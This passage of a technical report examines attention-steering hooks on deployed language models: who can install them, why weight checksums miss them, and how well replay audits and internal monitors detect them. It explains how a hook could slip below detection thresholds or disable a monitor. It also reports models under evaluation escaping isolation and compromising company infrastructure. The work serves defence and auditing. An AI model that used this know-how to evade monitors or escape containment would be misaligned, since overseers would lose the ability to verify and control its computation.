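1. Run prefill normally, and find the token the model is most likely to produce first, such as "Je".
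2. For each head, calculate how much the system instruction and the user's instruction each contribute directly to that token's score.
3. Select the heads in which the user's instruction contributes more, by at least a set margin.
4. In those heads, multiply the system instruction's cached values by 3.5 and the user instruction's by 0.25, then generate the answer from the edited cache.

In an invented example, the system instruction contributes −0.2 to the score of "Je" in one head and the user's instruction contributes 0.8. After the edit, the contributions are −0.7 and 0.2. Their sum falls from 0.6 to −0.5, so the head now lowers the score of "Je" and makes a French answer less likely. When several heads share cached values, V-Steer edits those values if any of the heads meets the condition.

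On one test with simple conflicts, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system instruction in 6.8% of cases without steering and 83.5% with V-Steer. Across three models and four versions of the test, V-Steer raised the rate from 4–18% to 70–92%. Adding a sentence to the system prompt saying that the model must always follow the constraint achieved at most 32%. Direct attention steering, tuned with the same effort, reached 58–79%.

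V-Steer did less well on IHEval, a broader benchmark. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 11.4 to 38.3. Adding a reminder to the prompt brought the score to 47.6, about the same as a trained competitor's 46.5. Without steering, the model scores 55.6 when the instructions do not conflict. When instructions were injected into tool results, V-Steer scored zero, the same as no steering, and only 11 with the reminder. V-Steer alone would therefore be a poor defence for an agent that reads web pages or emails.

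Steering every head gave slightly higher scores on the simple conflicts but raised the share of repetitive answers from 0.02% to 0.29%. When the two instructions agreed, V-Steer lowered average scores by 2 points and scores on two safety tests by about 8. A cruder version treats the whole system message and the whole user message as the conflicting instructions. It reduced accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, from 66.1% to 57.6%. Suppressing the user's message less strongly gave an MMLU accuracy of 64.2%, and the model still followed the system instruction in 60.6% of the simple conflicts.

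The researchers ran V-Steer with Hugging Face software, so using it on a production server would take more work. Step 2 uses attention weights, which a fused kernel does not return. But it needs only the row for the last prompt token, which a program can recompute from one query and the cached keys. A server that shares cached prompts between users would also need to edit a private copy, or the change would affect other requests that begin with the same text.

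### How much speed steering costs

The SEKA tests timed whole answers on long prompts with Qwen3 8B, while the V-Steer tests timed each generated token with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Without steering | With steering | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | 0.55 s | 1.58 s | 2.9 |
| SEKA | 0.55 s | 0.58 s | 1.05 |
| AdaSEKA | 0.55 s | 0.82 s | 1.5 |
| Direct attention steering | 10.3 ms | 24.7 ms | 2.4 |
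| V-Steer | 10.3 ms | 10.4 ms | 1.01 |

PASTA also increased peak memory from 27.6 to 50.8 gigabytes for a batch of ten prompts, while SEKA added only 0.03 gigabytes. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* attributes the 2.4-fold slowdown to using a slower implementation, which builds the full attention table at every step. The kernel in *GPA-VGGT* took 4% more time to add constants to the logits, so attention steering doesn't have to be this slow in software written for it.

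### What remote users can change

Several tools let users alter a model running on another machine, but most restrict them to settings the operator has prepared. With vLLM Hook, a request can change the strength, layers and vector of activation steering. In OrigaMI, the operator chooses the interventions before the server starts and can switch each one on or off while it runs. A request can opt out of an active intervention but cannot add a new one. Nine interventions, tested one at a time, reduced throughput by 1.8% on average.

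*vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in in a UK government code repository, lets each request carry its own steering vectors and applies them only to that request's rows, even when the engine batches requests. It can change the residual stream but has no built-in control over attention weights. Its developers ran it on open-weight models with up to a trillion parameters. In a smaller test, saving one layer's vectors for every token made vLLM about 20% slower.

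NNsight also supports remote execution, and *vLLM-Lens* recommends it for some work outside the residual stream. In the paper's test, NNsight was about ten times slower than the vLLM-Lens plug-in, but a newer version in development performed about the same on a single GPU.

All these tools need access to the model's internal computation. IBM notes that vLLM Hook works only with open-weight models, such as those from DeepSeek and Mistral. Someone using a model through an ordinary chat service can change the prompt, but can alter attention directly only if the operator has installed such a tool and lets them use it.

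## Who can install a hook on a deployed model?

Anyone who can run code in the process that serves a model can usually install a hook on it, even without permission to change the model's weights. This includes the company that runs the server and some of its employees. It may also include the company's software suppliers, because the company runs their code. People who use the model through an ordinary API normally can't install a hook.

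### What "model access" can mean

Researchers often describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's inner workings, such as activations (its internal vectors) or next-token probabilities. White-box access is full access, including the weights and the ability to fine-tune them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use the same three categories in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which proposes standard levels of access for outside evaluators.

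These categories are too broad to show who can install a hook. One person with grey-box access may receive only token probabilities, and so cannot change the computation. Another may be able to run any process on the model, including attaching a hook, but not copy its parameters. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls this second kind of access "de facto white-box" and classes it as a very light shade of grey.

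Authors also use these terms differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which sets out a way to investigate AI failures, uses "grey-box" for a company that deploys another company's model. Such a company has the logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but no access to the model's internals. Under the earlier definition, it would have only black-box access to the model.

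It is clearer to list the permissions separately. The table assumes that a person holds each one without the others.

| Permission | What it allows | Can the person edit attention in the deployed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Send prompts and receive answers | No. A prompt affects attention but cannot set the attention weights |
| Read the model weights | Copy the model's files | No, but they can attach any hook to their own copy |
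| Replace the model weights | Put different parameters on the server | Not with a hook. New weights can change attention, but the files change too |
| Read activations | Receive copies of internal values | No, if the software returns only copies |
| Set steering options | Adjust a tool that the operator has installed | Only if the tool edits attention, and only within its limits |
| Load plug-ins | Add code to the serving software | Usually |
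| Run code in the serving process | Change the program that computes the answers | Yes |

A hook works even if the operator keeps the weight files on read-only storage. The serving process reads the weights into memory as usual, and the hook changes values that the process computes from them.

Whether someone who can only replace the weights can install a hook can depend on which model files the server accepts. They can retrain the matrices that produce queries and keys, which changes attention for every later prompt, but this is an ordinary weight edit, not a hook. However, some model files can carry code that runs when a program opens them, as Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *(A)iSpy*, a study of malicious extensions to machine-learning software. If a server accepts such files, anyone allowed to replace the weights can also run code.

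If an operator lets users attach their own hooks to monitor activations, those users can also change the model's behaviour, because a forward hook can replace the output it reads. To give users read-only access, the operator has to write the hooks and share only the recorded values.

Steering options depend on what the operator has installed. A request to vLLM Hook, for example, can adjust activation steering, which changes attention only indirectly. Ko and colleagues explain that vLLM offers no way to read or modify a model's internal states without such a plug-in, so steering is possible only if the operator loads one.

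A plug-in's access to a model depends on the framework. According to Rahaman and colleagues, code running inside a PyTorch process can access internal values through the documented hooks. A plug-in for TensorRT, Nvidia's inference software, receives only the inputs it declares. In vLLM, the operator chooses the extension when starting the server, so someone who can edit the launch settings may be able to add code without changing any existing program file.

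### Why an ordinary API user normally cannot do it

Ordinary APIs accept text and a few settings, such as the maximum length of the answer. Some also let users make certain words more or less likely, but this adjustment takes effect after the last layer. Users can put an instruction in capital letters or repeat it, which may make the model attend to it more, but the model's own queries and keys still determine by how much.

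A company that builds a product on someone else's API has more influence over the answers because it writes the system prompt and decides which documents the software retrieves. It still cannot multiply an attention weight by a chosen number, because the API request has no field for that number and the model runs on another company's machine.

Outside evaluators can be an exception. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that offer some grey-box and white-box tools without handing over the model's parameters. They warn that deeper access can allow tampering unless the company adds safeguards. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which combine black-box, grey-box or white-box access with increasing amounts of information about the model. An agreement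 that named one of these levels would still need to specify whether the evaluator may change internal values during a run or only read them.

### Who holds these permissions

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer has every permission in the table. They can attach any hook, but it affects only the copies they run. If they then offer the model to the public, they become its host, and their hook affects everyone who uses the service.

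A hosting company chooses the inference engine, plug-ins, launch settings and prompt template, so it can install a hook on any open-weight model it serves without asking the model's developer. The developer of a closed model is often also its host and has the same control. Ko and colleagues argue that providers need a way to correct problems while a model is running, because taking it out of service for retraining disrupts the applications that depend on it. However, customers see only the model's name and its answers, so they can't distinguish a correction from an undisclosed change in behaviour.

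An employee's permissions at the host depend on their job. An engineer who maintains the serving software can add a hook, and so can someone who approves changes to the launch settings. A researcher who can download the weights for experiments may have no access to the live service. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret changes to AI systems, rates attacks by insiders as moderately likely. It singles out senior executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need, and junior engineers with direct access to training systems. The report deals mainly with training, but the same reasoning applies to the people who run inference servers.

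A software supplier doesn't need an account on the host's machines to install a hook, because the host installs the supplier's code itself. Frameworks are designed to accept such code. Rahaman and colleagues say this is because no single framework can support the variety of chips that models run on without outside extensions, and because isolating an extension would be slower, since data would have to be copied back and forth. They showed that a malicious extension can observe and alter a model's internal values during training and inference.

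The supplier of a model with a new architecture often provides the code for each forward() function along with the weights, and whoever wrote that code can change how the model computes attention without using a hook. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face required users to run such code. They also cite a survey that found, across five platforms, more than 45,000 repositories with model code that runs automatically. None of the platforms isolated this code from the rest of the user's system. In their own experiments, malicious model code made models memorise secrets that the researchers had planted in public datasets used for fine-tuning.

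Even someone who supplies what looks like configuration can affect a model. A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the sequence of tokens the model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that an altered template can change a model's answers under chosen conditions without changing its weights. The template changes the text that reaches the model rather than editing attention directly. Configuration files for steering tools are closer to attention hooks. Ko and colleagues hope that developers will share the files that specify which parts of a model vLLM Hook uses. A company that adopts one of these files relies on the file's author for part of the model's behaviour, even if it has inspected the plug-in's code.

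An intruder starts with none of these permissions and has to acquire one of the last two in the table. Installing a hook only requires getting a small piece of code into the company's systems, whereas stealing the model requires getting a very large file out. Stolen weights give the thief a separate copy while the company's customers continue to use the original, but a hook on the company's server changes the answers those customers receive.

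An AI agent has whatever permissions its account has. If a company lets an agent edit and deploy its serving software, the agent can install a hook just as an engineer can. An agent might also acquire permissions that nobody gave it. Banerjee and Aarne included misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers, but thought that models at the time probably lacked the abilities needed to tamper with another model. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models under evaluation escaped their isolation and compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure. Companies therefore have to consider agents as well as people when they decide who can access a serving process.

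### What weight-centred security covers

Much of the early work on securing advanced AI concerned theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts to define five levels of security for companies that develop frontier models. It covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It acknowledges that a model's integrity also matters, but does not address it.

RAND concentrated on weights for two reasons. First, weights are valuable because they combine the results of expensive computation, training data and research, and someone who obtains them needs little more than computing power and knowledge of the architecture to use the model without restrictions. Second, weights are easier to protect than many other secrets. Nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers the way an engineer can remember an architecture, and the size of the files makes unauthorised copying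 easier to notice. Most work with a model doesn't require copying all its weights, so companies can put them behind interfaces that resist copying.

These reasons don't apply to hooks. A hook is small and can be installed without sending any data out of the company, so monitoring for large outgoing transfers would miss it. An interface that accepts only prompts and returns only text prevents both theft and hooks, but one that blocks copying while allowing arbitrary processes to run beside the model, as with de facto white-box access, prevents theft and still leaves the computation open to changes.

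Some measures against theft also reduce the risk of hooks, since limiting who can log in to a company's servers also limits who can alter them. But a company can meet a standard for keeping weights secret without checking who can change its serving software. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the earlier framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. It lists 44 ways attackers might obtain them, and it too is about unauthorised disclosure.

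Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. Their definition covers the model weights, the training data, and the infrastructure for training and inference. An unauthorised attention hook therefore violates integrity even if the weights remain secret, while a hook that the operator has approved and documented does not.

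Their account of how attackers might proceed is narrower than the definition. They consider poisoned training data the main danger, but also discuss changing the weights directly and replacing the whole model. They mention faults planted in training infrastructure but don't analyse them. They don't discuss changes to the running inference code, though their general recommendations for infrastructure, such as strict access controls and logs that nobody can alter, would still apply to it.

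Some checks for weight tampering would miss a hook. Setting many weights to zero leaves visible zeros in the file, and adding random noise raises the model's error above the value the developers recorded when they saved that version. A hook doesn't change the file, so a test that loads the saved weights into separate, clean software would give the normal error. The test would have to run through the live service to have any chance of revealing the hook.

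### What a checksum of the weights can establish

A checksum is a short value that a program computes from a file. With a suitable cryptographic method, changing even one number in the file changes the checksum, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same checksum. Checksums are therefore well suited to defending against an attacker who replaces a model's weights with a poisoned version. Banerjee and Aarne recommend them, along with signed checkpoints, as the most promising defence against this attack.

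They cannot reveal a hook, because the hook is not part of what they measure. Let θ₀ be the approved weights and θ the weights on the server. The check compares

H(θ) with H(θ₀)

where H is the checksum function. If the files are intact, the two values match. The service may nevertheless be computing f_h(x; θ) instead of f(x; θ), with the hook h attached. Neither f nor h appears in the comparison, so the result is the same in both cases. All three of the Qwen2.5 runs described at the beginning, with and without a hook, would have passed this check.

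An operator can also compute checksums for the program files, which would expose a modified library if someone had recorded the correct value beforehand. But a server's behaviour also depends on its launch settings, the configuration files its plug-ins read, and sometimes options that arrive with each request. A program can also attach a hook in memory after the check, without changing any file. And an unmodified plug-in can still do something the operator doesn't want. Rahaman and colleagues make this point about package signing, which authenticates the package but not what it does to a model's internal values.

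A checksum of the computation itself is harder to verify, because there may be nothing to compare it with. Many frameworks merge and rearrange a model's operations before running it to make it faster, and the result depends on the software versions, optimisation level and hardware. Two honest servers with the same weights can therefore run different sequences of operations, and Rahaman and colleagues note that no public registry lists the correct optimised form of each model.

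Even a checksum of the whole download is useful only if the reference value can be trusted. Many people run open-weight models from GGUF files, which combine compressed weights, settings and a chat template in a single file. In April 2026, according to Fogel and colleagues, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million of these files in about 180,000 repositories. The original developers usually publish uncompressed weights, and volunteers produce the GGUF versions. Compression changes the weights, so the developer's checksum no longer applies. The volunteer's checksum covers the template too, but it shows only that the download matches what the volunteer uploaded, so the check still succeeds if the volunteer altered the template before uploading.

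### Grok's altered prompt

In May 2025, an unauthorised change outside the weights affected a public chatbot. Grok, which is built into the social network X, began to answer unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Its developer, xAI, explained in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that someone had modified the Grok response bot's prompt early on May 14 so that it would give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI said the change violated its policies and bypassed its process for reviewing prompt changes.

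Newsday (2025) attributed the change to an xAI employee. The company named nobody in its statement, but promised new checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The person responsible for the incident edited text that the software added to users' conversations, rather than installing a hook. This required only permission to edit that text, or a way around the rules on who could do so. Protecting the weights from theft would not have prevented the change, and a checksum of the weights would not have revealed it. Installing an attention hook would have required access to the serving software, which is deeper than access to the prompt, but the relevant safeguard would still have been control over who can change a live service.

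Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI traced the problem to a software update on July 7, 2025, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), and removed the outdated code. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the company blamed an old instruction in the system prompt, not the underlying language model. A routine software update had changed the chatbot's public behaviour without any intrusion.

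None of these accounts describes an attention hook, and no public incident in the research on AI integrity and model supply chains discussed above involves one. This is only weak evidence that nobody has used one without permission. Users noticed the changes to Grok because the answers were conspicuous. They would be less likely to notice a hook that slightly reduced attention to one kind of instruction, and a published system prompt would not reveal it.

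## Can an auditor tell that a model's computation was altered?

An auditor who sees only a model's answers can sometimes show that its behaviour has changed, but not what changed it. An auditor who has the approved weights can repeat the computation and find smaller differences. Several methods do this well for substituted or compressed models, but their main tests don't include attention hooks installed by the operator.

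### The Inference Attribution Problem

If a chatbot keeps recommending one company's products, the cause could be its training, a hidden system prompt, the documents it retrieves, or a change to its computation. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) calls the difficulty of telling these causes apart the "Inference Attribution Problem". The paper is conceptual and offers no evidence that any major provider secretly steers its models.

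Its main proposition concerns edits to output probabilities. Let P(w) be the probability that a model gives to the next token w after a fixed prompt. Let Q be any other distribution over the tokens that P allows. The operator can always turn P into Q by adding

s(w) = log(Q(w) / P(w))

to the score of each token. The proof takes one line. Adding s(w) to a score multiplies the token's probability by exp(s(w)), before the softmax divides by the total, and

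P(w) × exp(s(w)) = P(w) × Q(w) / P(w) = Q(w)

These values already sum to one, so dividing by the total changes nothing. A different model whose own weights produce Q would give the same answers without any edit, so nobody can tell the two systems apart by their answers.

Suppose a model has to name one of three invented brands, and the operator wants to promote Gamma at Alpha's expense.

| Token | Original probability | Added to the score | Effect on the probability | New probability |
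|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.5 | −0.92 | × 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Beta | 0.3 | 0 | × 1 | 0.3 |
| Gamma | 0.2 | 0.92 | × 2.5 | 0.5 |

An auditor who asks the question a million times will learn very precisely that the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, but cannot tell from the answers whether the operator edited the scores or trained the model to prefer Gamma.

An attention hook has less freedom than an edit to the scores. Suppose that only one head affects the three scores, and that it divides its attention between two tokens. The first would add 1 to Alpha's score if it had all the attention, and the second would add 1 to Gamma's. If the first token's share is p, the scores are p, 0 and 1 − p, and Beta's probability is

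1 / (exp(p) + 1 + exp(1 − p))

This stays between 21% and 23% whatever share the hook sets. Editing the scores instead could raise it to 90%. Hooks on many heads and layers can do more, but Camargo's proof does not show that they can produce every distribution.

An auditor cannot prove from a model's answers alone that an attention hook was responsible for them, because an edit to the output scores can produce the same distribution. Some hooks, such as one that scales a whole head by a constant, also give the same answers as an edit to the weights.

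### Comparing a service with a reference

Camargo suggests comparing the live service with a reference copy of the model. If both return probabilities, one measure of the difference is the total variation distance,

½ × Σ |P_served(w) − P_ref(w)|

In the example, this is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3, so 30% of the probability has moved to a different token.

Many services return only text, so the auditor has to estimate how the model differs from a trusted reference by comparing repeated answers. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes an audit of this kind that needs probabilities only from the reference, and considers services that deviate either constantly or intermittently. Such tests can miss small changes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier method that draws about 100 reference answers per prompt but could not reliably distinguish a model compressed to 8-bit numbers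 from the original.

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines service integrity similarly. The distribution of the service's answers must stay within a distance ε of the contracted model's, and the bill must follow the published prices. Under this definition, a hook violates integrity only if it shifts the distribution of answers by more than ε. An operator who wants to detect any tampering with a server needs a stricter test.

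A difference from the reference run can have an innocent cause, such as another version of the model, a different system prompt or different sampling settings. An auditor can rule out most of these causes by doing the reference run with the approved weights, the full prompt and the service's sampling settings.

An auditor can use internal values to narrow the search further. If a hook changes attention in layer 20, the values for the same text stay normal through layer 19 and first differ at layer 20. An edited W_O in that layer could produce the same pattern, so the auditor would also need to check the weights in memory.

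### How ordinary differences set the threshold

Two unaltered runs of the same model often differ slightly, because rounding depends on the order of additions, which varies with hardware, software and the other requests in the batch. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one inference engine ran the same prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding and produced 80 different answers.

An auditor needs a threshold that separates rounding error from real changes to the computation. *IMMACULATE* (2026) bases its threshold on the distance between the service's logits and those of an ideal run at full precision. Rounding should keep this distance within a stable range, while a substituted or heavily compressed model should exceed it.

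The auditor feeds the service's prompt and answer to the reference model and compares its computation with the service's at each token position. Comparing two independently generated answers is not enough, because one different token can change the rest of an answer. Processing an existing answer is also faster than generating one, because the reference model can process all the tokens together, as in prefill.

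*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that compares activations from the last layer. Every 32 tokens, the service records the 128 largest values and their positions in a 258-byte fingerprint. The auditor repeats the computation and compares the exponents, which give each value's rough size, and then the remaining digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much on average.

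Ong and colleagues chose this threshold after testing different GPUs and attention kernels. Honest runs differed in at most 28 exponents. When the service added a secret system prompt, at least 67 differed, even though the shortest prompt only told the model to praise tacos. With a different model, at least 125 differed. TOPLOC classified every case in these tests correctly, but Ong and colleagues expect small changes to a prompt or to the weights to be much harder to detect.

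Token-DiFR, the first of two methods in *DiFR*, needs no fingerprint. The service and the auditor use the same random seed, so they add the same random noise to the model's scores before picking the highest. The auditor then measures how far the service's token falls below the best token in the reference run:

δ = (reference score of the best token) − (reference score of the service's token)

Suppose "blue" scores 7.2 and "green" scores 7.1, including the noise. Returning "blue" gives a δ of 0, and returning "green" gives 0.1, which rounding could explain. Returning a token that scores 4.0 gives 3.2, which is much more suspicious. The auditor averages δ over many tokens because more than 98% of tokens match exactly in honest runs, and often more than 95% match even when a setting is slightly wrong.

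Token-DiFR distinguished models compressed to 4-bit numbers from unaltered ones almost perfectly using 300 tokens. It needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect a compressed KV cache. Activation-DiFR, the second method, compares a short random projection of the internal activations and needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. It also sent 25% to 75% less data than earlier fingerprinting methods for the same accuracy.

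The honest machines used to set the detection threshold affect what an auditor can detect. When Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold for Qwen3-30B-A3B using several types of GPU, Token-DiFR could not reliably tell a sampling temperature of 1.1 from the correct value of 1.0. It could do so with a few thousand tokens when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the service. An auditor who accepts many kinds of machine is therefore more likely to miss a hook with a weak effect.

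Fingerprints such as TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR show that the approved model produces certain activations when given the text, but not that it generated the text. Token-DiFR also checks the choice of tokens, but it requires the service's sampling method and seed. For open models, an auditor can avoid this requirement by requesting greedy decoding, although a dishonest service could treat those requests differently.

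Replay can also detect a hook only in the requests that the auditor checks. If a hook affects one request in 1,000, a random sample of 100 requests has a 9.5% chance of including an affected one, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. Averaging over the whole sample could still hide the difference, so the auditor would need to examine each request separately, which leaves fewer tokens for each decision.

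### Checking selected layers with TensorCommitments

Replaying an answer requires a GPU large enough to run the model. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, describe a method that lets a small computer check selected parts of the calculation instead. It has five steps:

1. A trusted party publishes the model and a set of cryptographic parameters.
2. The service runs the model, encodes the internal values from every layer in a polynomial, and sends the user a short commitment to that polynomial with the answer.
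3. The verifier then chooses which layers and values to check.
4. The service reveals those values, with a proof that they match the commitment.
5. The verifier checks the proof and recomputes the chosen values from their inputs and the published weights, allowing a small tolerance for rounding.

The commitment prevents the service from changing its internal values after it learns which ones the verifier will check. The proof uses a fact about polynomials: f(X) − y is divisible by X − w exactly when f(w) = y. Suppose the service stores the values 2, 5 and 10 at positions 1, 2 and 3. The polynomial X² + 1 passes through all three. If the service correctly reports the second value as 5, then

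X² + 1 − 5 = X² − 4 = (X − 2)(X + 2)

and the division leaves no remainder. If it reports 6, dividing X² − 5 by X − 2 leaves a remainder of −1, so it cannot produce a valid proof. The real method uses polynomials with several variables, which makes the calculation faster, and hides the polynomial itself from the verifier.

The method checks only a sample, so its guarantee is statistical. Let p be the probability that the verifier selects an altered layer, ρ the share of wrong values in that layer, and k the number of values the verifier checks there. Apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, the probability of accepting the altered run is at most

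1 − p × (1 − (1 − ρ)^k)

If p is 0.5, ρ is 0.1 and k is 20, this limit is 56%. Checking more values in the same layer cannot bring it below 50%, because half the time the verifier does not select that layer.

An attention hook in one layer makes that layer's output inconsistent with its input, but later layers process the altered values normally. Those layers would pass the verifier's checks even if the answer had changed completely. The verifier would detect the hook only if it selected the layer with the hook and the change exceeded the tolerance for rounding.

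LLaMA2 13B took 10.2 seconds to answer, and TensorCommitments added 98.6 milliseconds for the service and 12 milliseconds for the verifier. It detected 96.0% of the attacks in the main comparison, and between 94.9% and 96.3% on three newer models with 9 to 14 billion parameters. TOPLOC, which had a perfect result in its own tests, detected only 82.6% because Baser and colleagues included changes designed to leave its fingerprint nearly intact. zkLLM, which proves every operation cryptographically, detected all the attacks but took 803 seconds to produce a proof.

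These attacks added noise to weights or activations, or altered the text. Baser and colleagues mention malicious hooks as a realistic source of such noise, so their test is closer to detecting an operator's hook than the TOPLOC or DiFR tests are. But random noise differs from a hook that shifts attention toward a chosen instruction, so the detection rates may not apply to that kind of hook.

When the verifier chose layers at random and the service knew this selection rule, 10.6% of attacks changed the output without detection. Always checking the most influential layers reduced this to 4.0%, but the other layers were never checked.

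### When the weights are secret

TOPLOC, DiFR and TensorCommitments all require the verifier to have the model weights. A developer can use them to check its own servers, and customers can use them to check open models, but customers of a closed model cannot. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences for AI services and found that customers would need the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider.

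*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way for providers to cooperate with an audit without revealing their weights. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule. Read-only hooks record internal values as the model runs. A separate program proves that a random sample of the calculations matches the commitment, within the expected rounding error. Producing a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, while checking a proof of that size takes about 10 milliseconds on a CPU.

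The method mainly targets providers that cut costs, for example by substituting a smaller model. By default, it guarantees detection only if at least half of the computation in a category, measured by cost, is wrong. Lowering this threshold to one tenth makes proofs about 6.6 times as expensive. An attention hook saves the provider no money and may affect only a few heads, so it could easily fall below either threshold. Song's guarantee also excludes small changes to the output tokens if the provider has paid for the full computation.

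### Monitors inside the model

Other methods look for unusual patterns in a model's internal values instead of repeating the computation. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, measure how the vector at the last prompt token changes from one layer to the next. If h_l is the vector at layer l, the change is

δ_l = h_(l+1) − h_l

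The monitor standardises each entry of δ_l by subtracting its mean over 200 clean examples and dividing by its standard deviation. The layer's score is the length of the resulting vector. Suppose one entry normally has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and another has mean 5 and standard deviation 2. If a prompt produces 1.5 and 6, the standardised values are 5 and 0.5, and the score is √(25 + 0.25), or about 5.0. The first entry moved less than the second but contributes almost all of the score because it normally varies so little.

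The monitor then combines the scores from all layers, accounting for how they normally vary together. If the total exceeds a threshold, the software returns a fixed safe message. On four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the monitor detected every prompt injection that used ordinary text and 92% to 100% of one type of jailbreak. It also reduced the average success rate of backdoors to between 0.7% and 4.2%, not counting two models described below. Its main drawback was false alarms. In the backdoor tests, it blocked an average of 12% to 16% of harmless prompts.

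*MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar monitor against 40 kinds of attack on five open models. The monitor combines a classifier trained on known attacks with a measure of distance from normal activity. When the researchers left one kind of attack out of the training data, the monitor detected 81.1% of attacks of that kind and raised false alarms on 0.7% of harmless inputs. When they left out a whole category, it detected 78.1%. Detection fell to 5% on a new model without recalibration.

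This monitor can raise an alarm even when an attack fails. Guo and colleagues found that internal values were barely better than chance at predicting whether an attack succeeded, because an attack can disturb how the model processes a prompt even when the model then refuses.

Both monitors were built to find unusual inputs or triggers, whereas an operator's hook may act on every request. If the operator calibrates the monitor after the hook is installed, the hook's effects become part of the normal pattern. Min and colleagues had a similar problem with two backdoored models that misbehaved even on clean prompts. The monitor missed about 77% of the triggered prompts for these models, and the researchers excluded both from the averages above. Both monitors also examine only the last prompt token, so they do not cover a hook that acts only during decoding.

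The table shows which of the main tests for each method comes closest to an attention hook. None of them rescales attention.

| Method | What it compares | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Final activations with a repeated run | A secret system prompt |
| DiFR | Tokens or activations with a repeated run | A compressed KV cache |
| TensorCommitments | Selected values with recomputed ones | Noise added to activations |
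| FlashProve-Next | Sampled calculations with a secret commitment | Compressed matrix calculations |
| Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints | Changes between layers with clean examples | Backdoors in fine-tuned weights |
| MechAudit-40 | Activity across layers with clean examples | Backdoors in training data or weights |

The classifiers in Ferrara's experiments, described earlier, are the best direct evidence that a monitor can detect an internal edit. But Ferrara trained them on known edits and controlled the software that recorded the internal values.

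An operator's own hook removes that second advantage. Guo and colleagues assume that the serving software, the recording of activations and the monitor's thresholds are trustworthy. But a monitor in the serving process depends on that process to supply its data and deliver its alarms, so anyone who can install a hook there can usually also disable the monitor or change what it receives. Even a monitor that nobody has tampered with may read a value before another hook changes it, because PyTorch runs hooks in sequence.

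Moving the monitor to another machine protects its code and thresholds, but not the data it receives. The auditor must either repeat the computation independently or have separate evidence of what the server is running, such as remote attestation.

### Row sums and timing

One simple check is whether each row of attention weights sums to one, apart from rounding. It works for only one of the ways to rescale attention. In the earlier worked example, a hook multiplied the first of four attention weights by 4:

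| Edit | Total of the attention weights | Does the check detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale without renormalising | 1.3 | Yes |
| Rescale and renormalise | 1 | No |
| Add log 4 to the logit | 1 | No |
| Multiply the value vector by 4 | 1 | No |

The check also has to run after the hook, and fused attention kernels never store the full row.

For a stronger check, the auditor could recompute the head's output from its queries, keys and values. In the example, the normal output is (1, 9) and renormalised rescaling gives (3.08, 6.92), so this check would catch the edit even though the weights sum to one. It would miss an enlarged value vector if the auditor used the altered value, so the auditor would have to recompute the value from the layer's input and the approved weights. All these checks depend on accurate records from the server.

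Timing is easier to measure from outside, and Camargo lists it among the signals that might reveal a change at runtime. A hook that forces the server to use slower attention code could more than double the time per token, but V-Steer added only about 1%. Longer prompts, busy servers, slower GPUs, network delays and cache misses can all add more than that.

Suppose the time per token varies between requests with a standard deviation of 10%. An auditor would need about 1,600 independent requests before the change and another 1,600 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% slowdown at the 5% significance level. Even a clear result would show only that the service had become slower, which a software update or a move to different hardware could also cause. An operator could also offset a hook's delay by using a faster machine.

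## How can an operator prevent unauthorised hooks?

An operator prevents unauthorised hooks mainly by controlling which code can run in the serving process. Signatures and start-up checks stop unapproved code from loading when a server starts. To stop anyone adding it later, the operator restricts staff access, debugging interfaces and the loading of code after start-up. The aim is runtime integrity, meaning the server runs only the computation the operator approved.

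### One deployment, from build to running server

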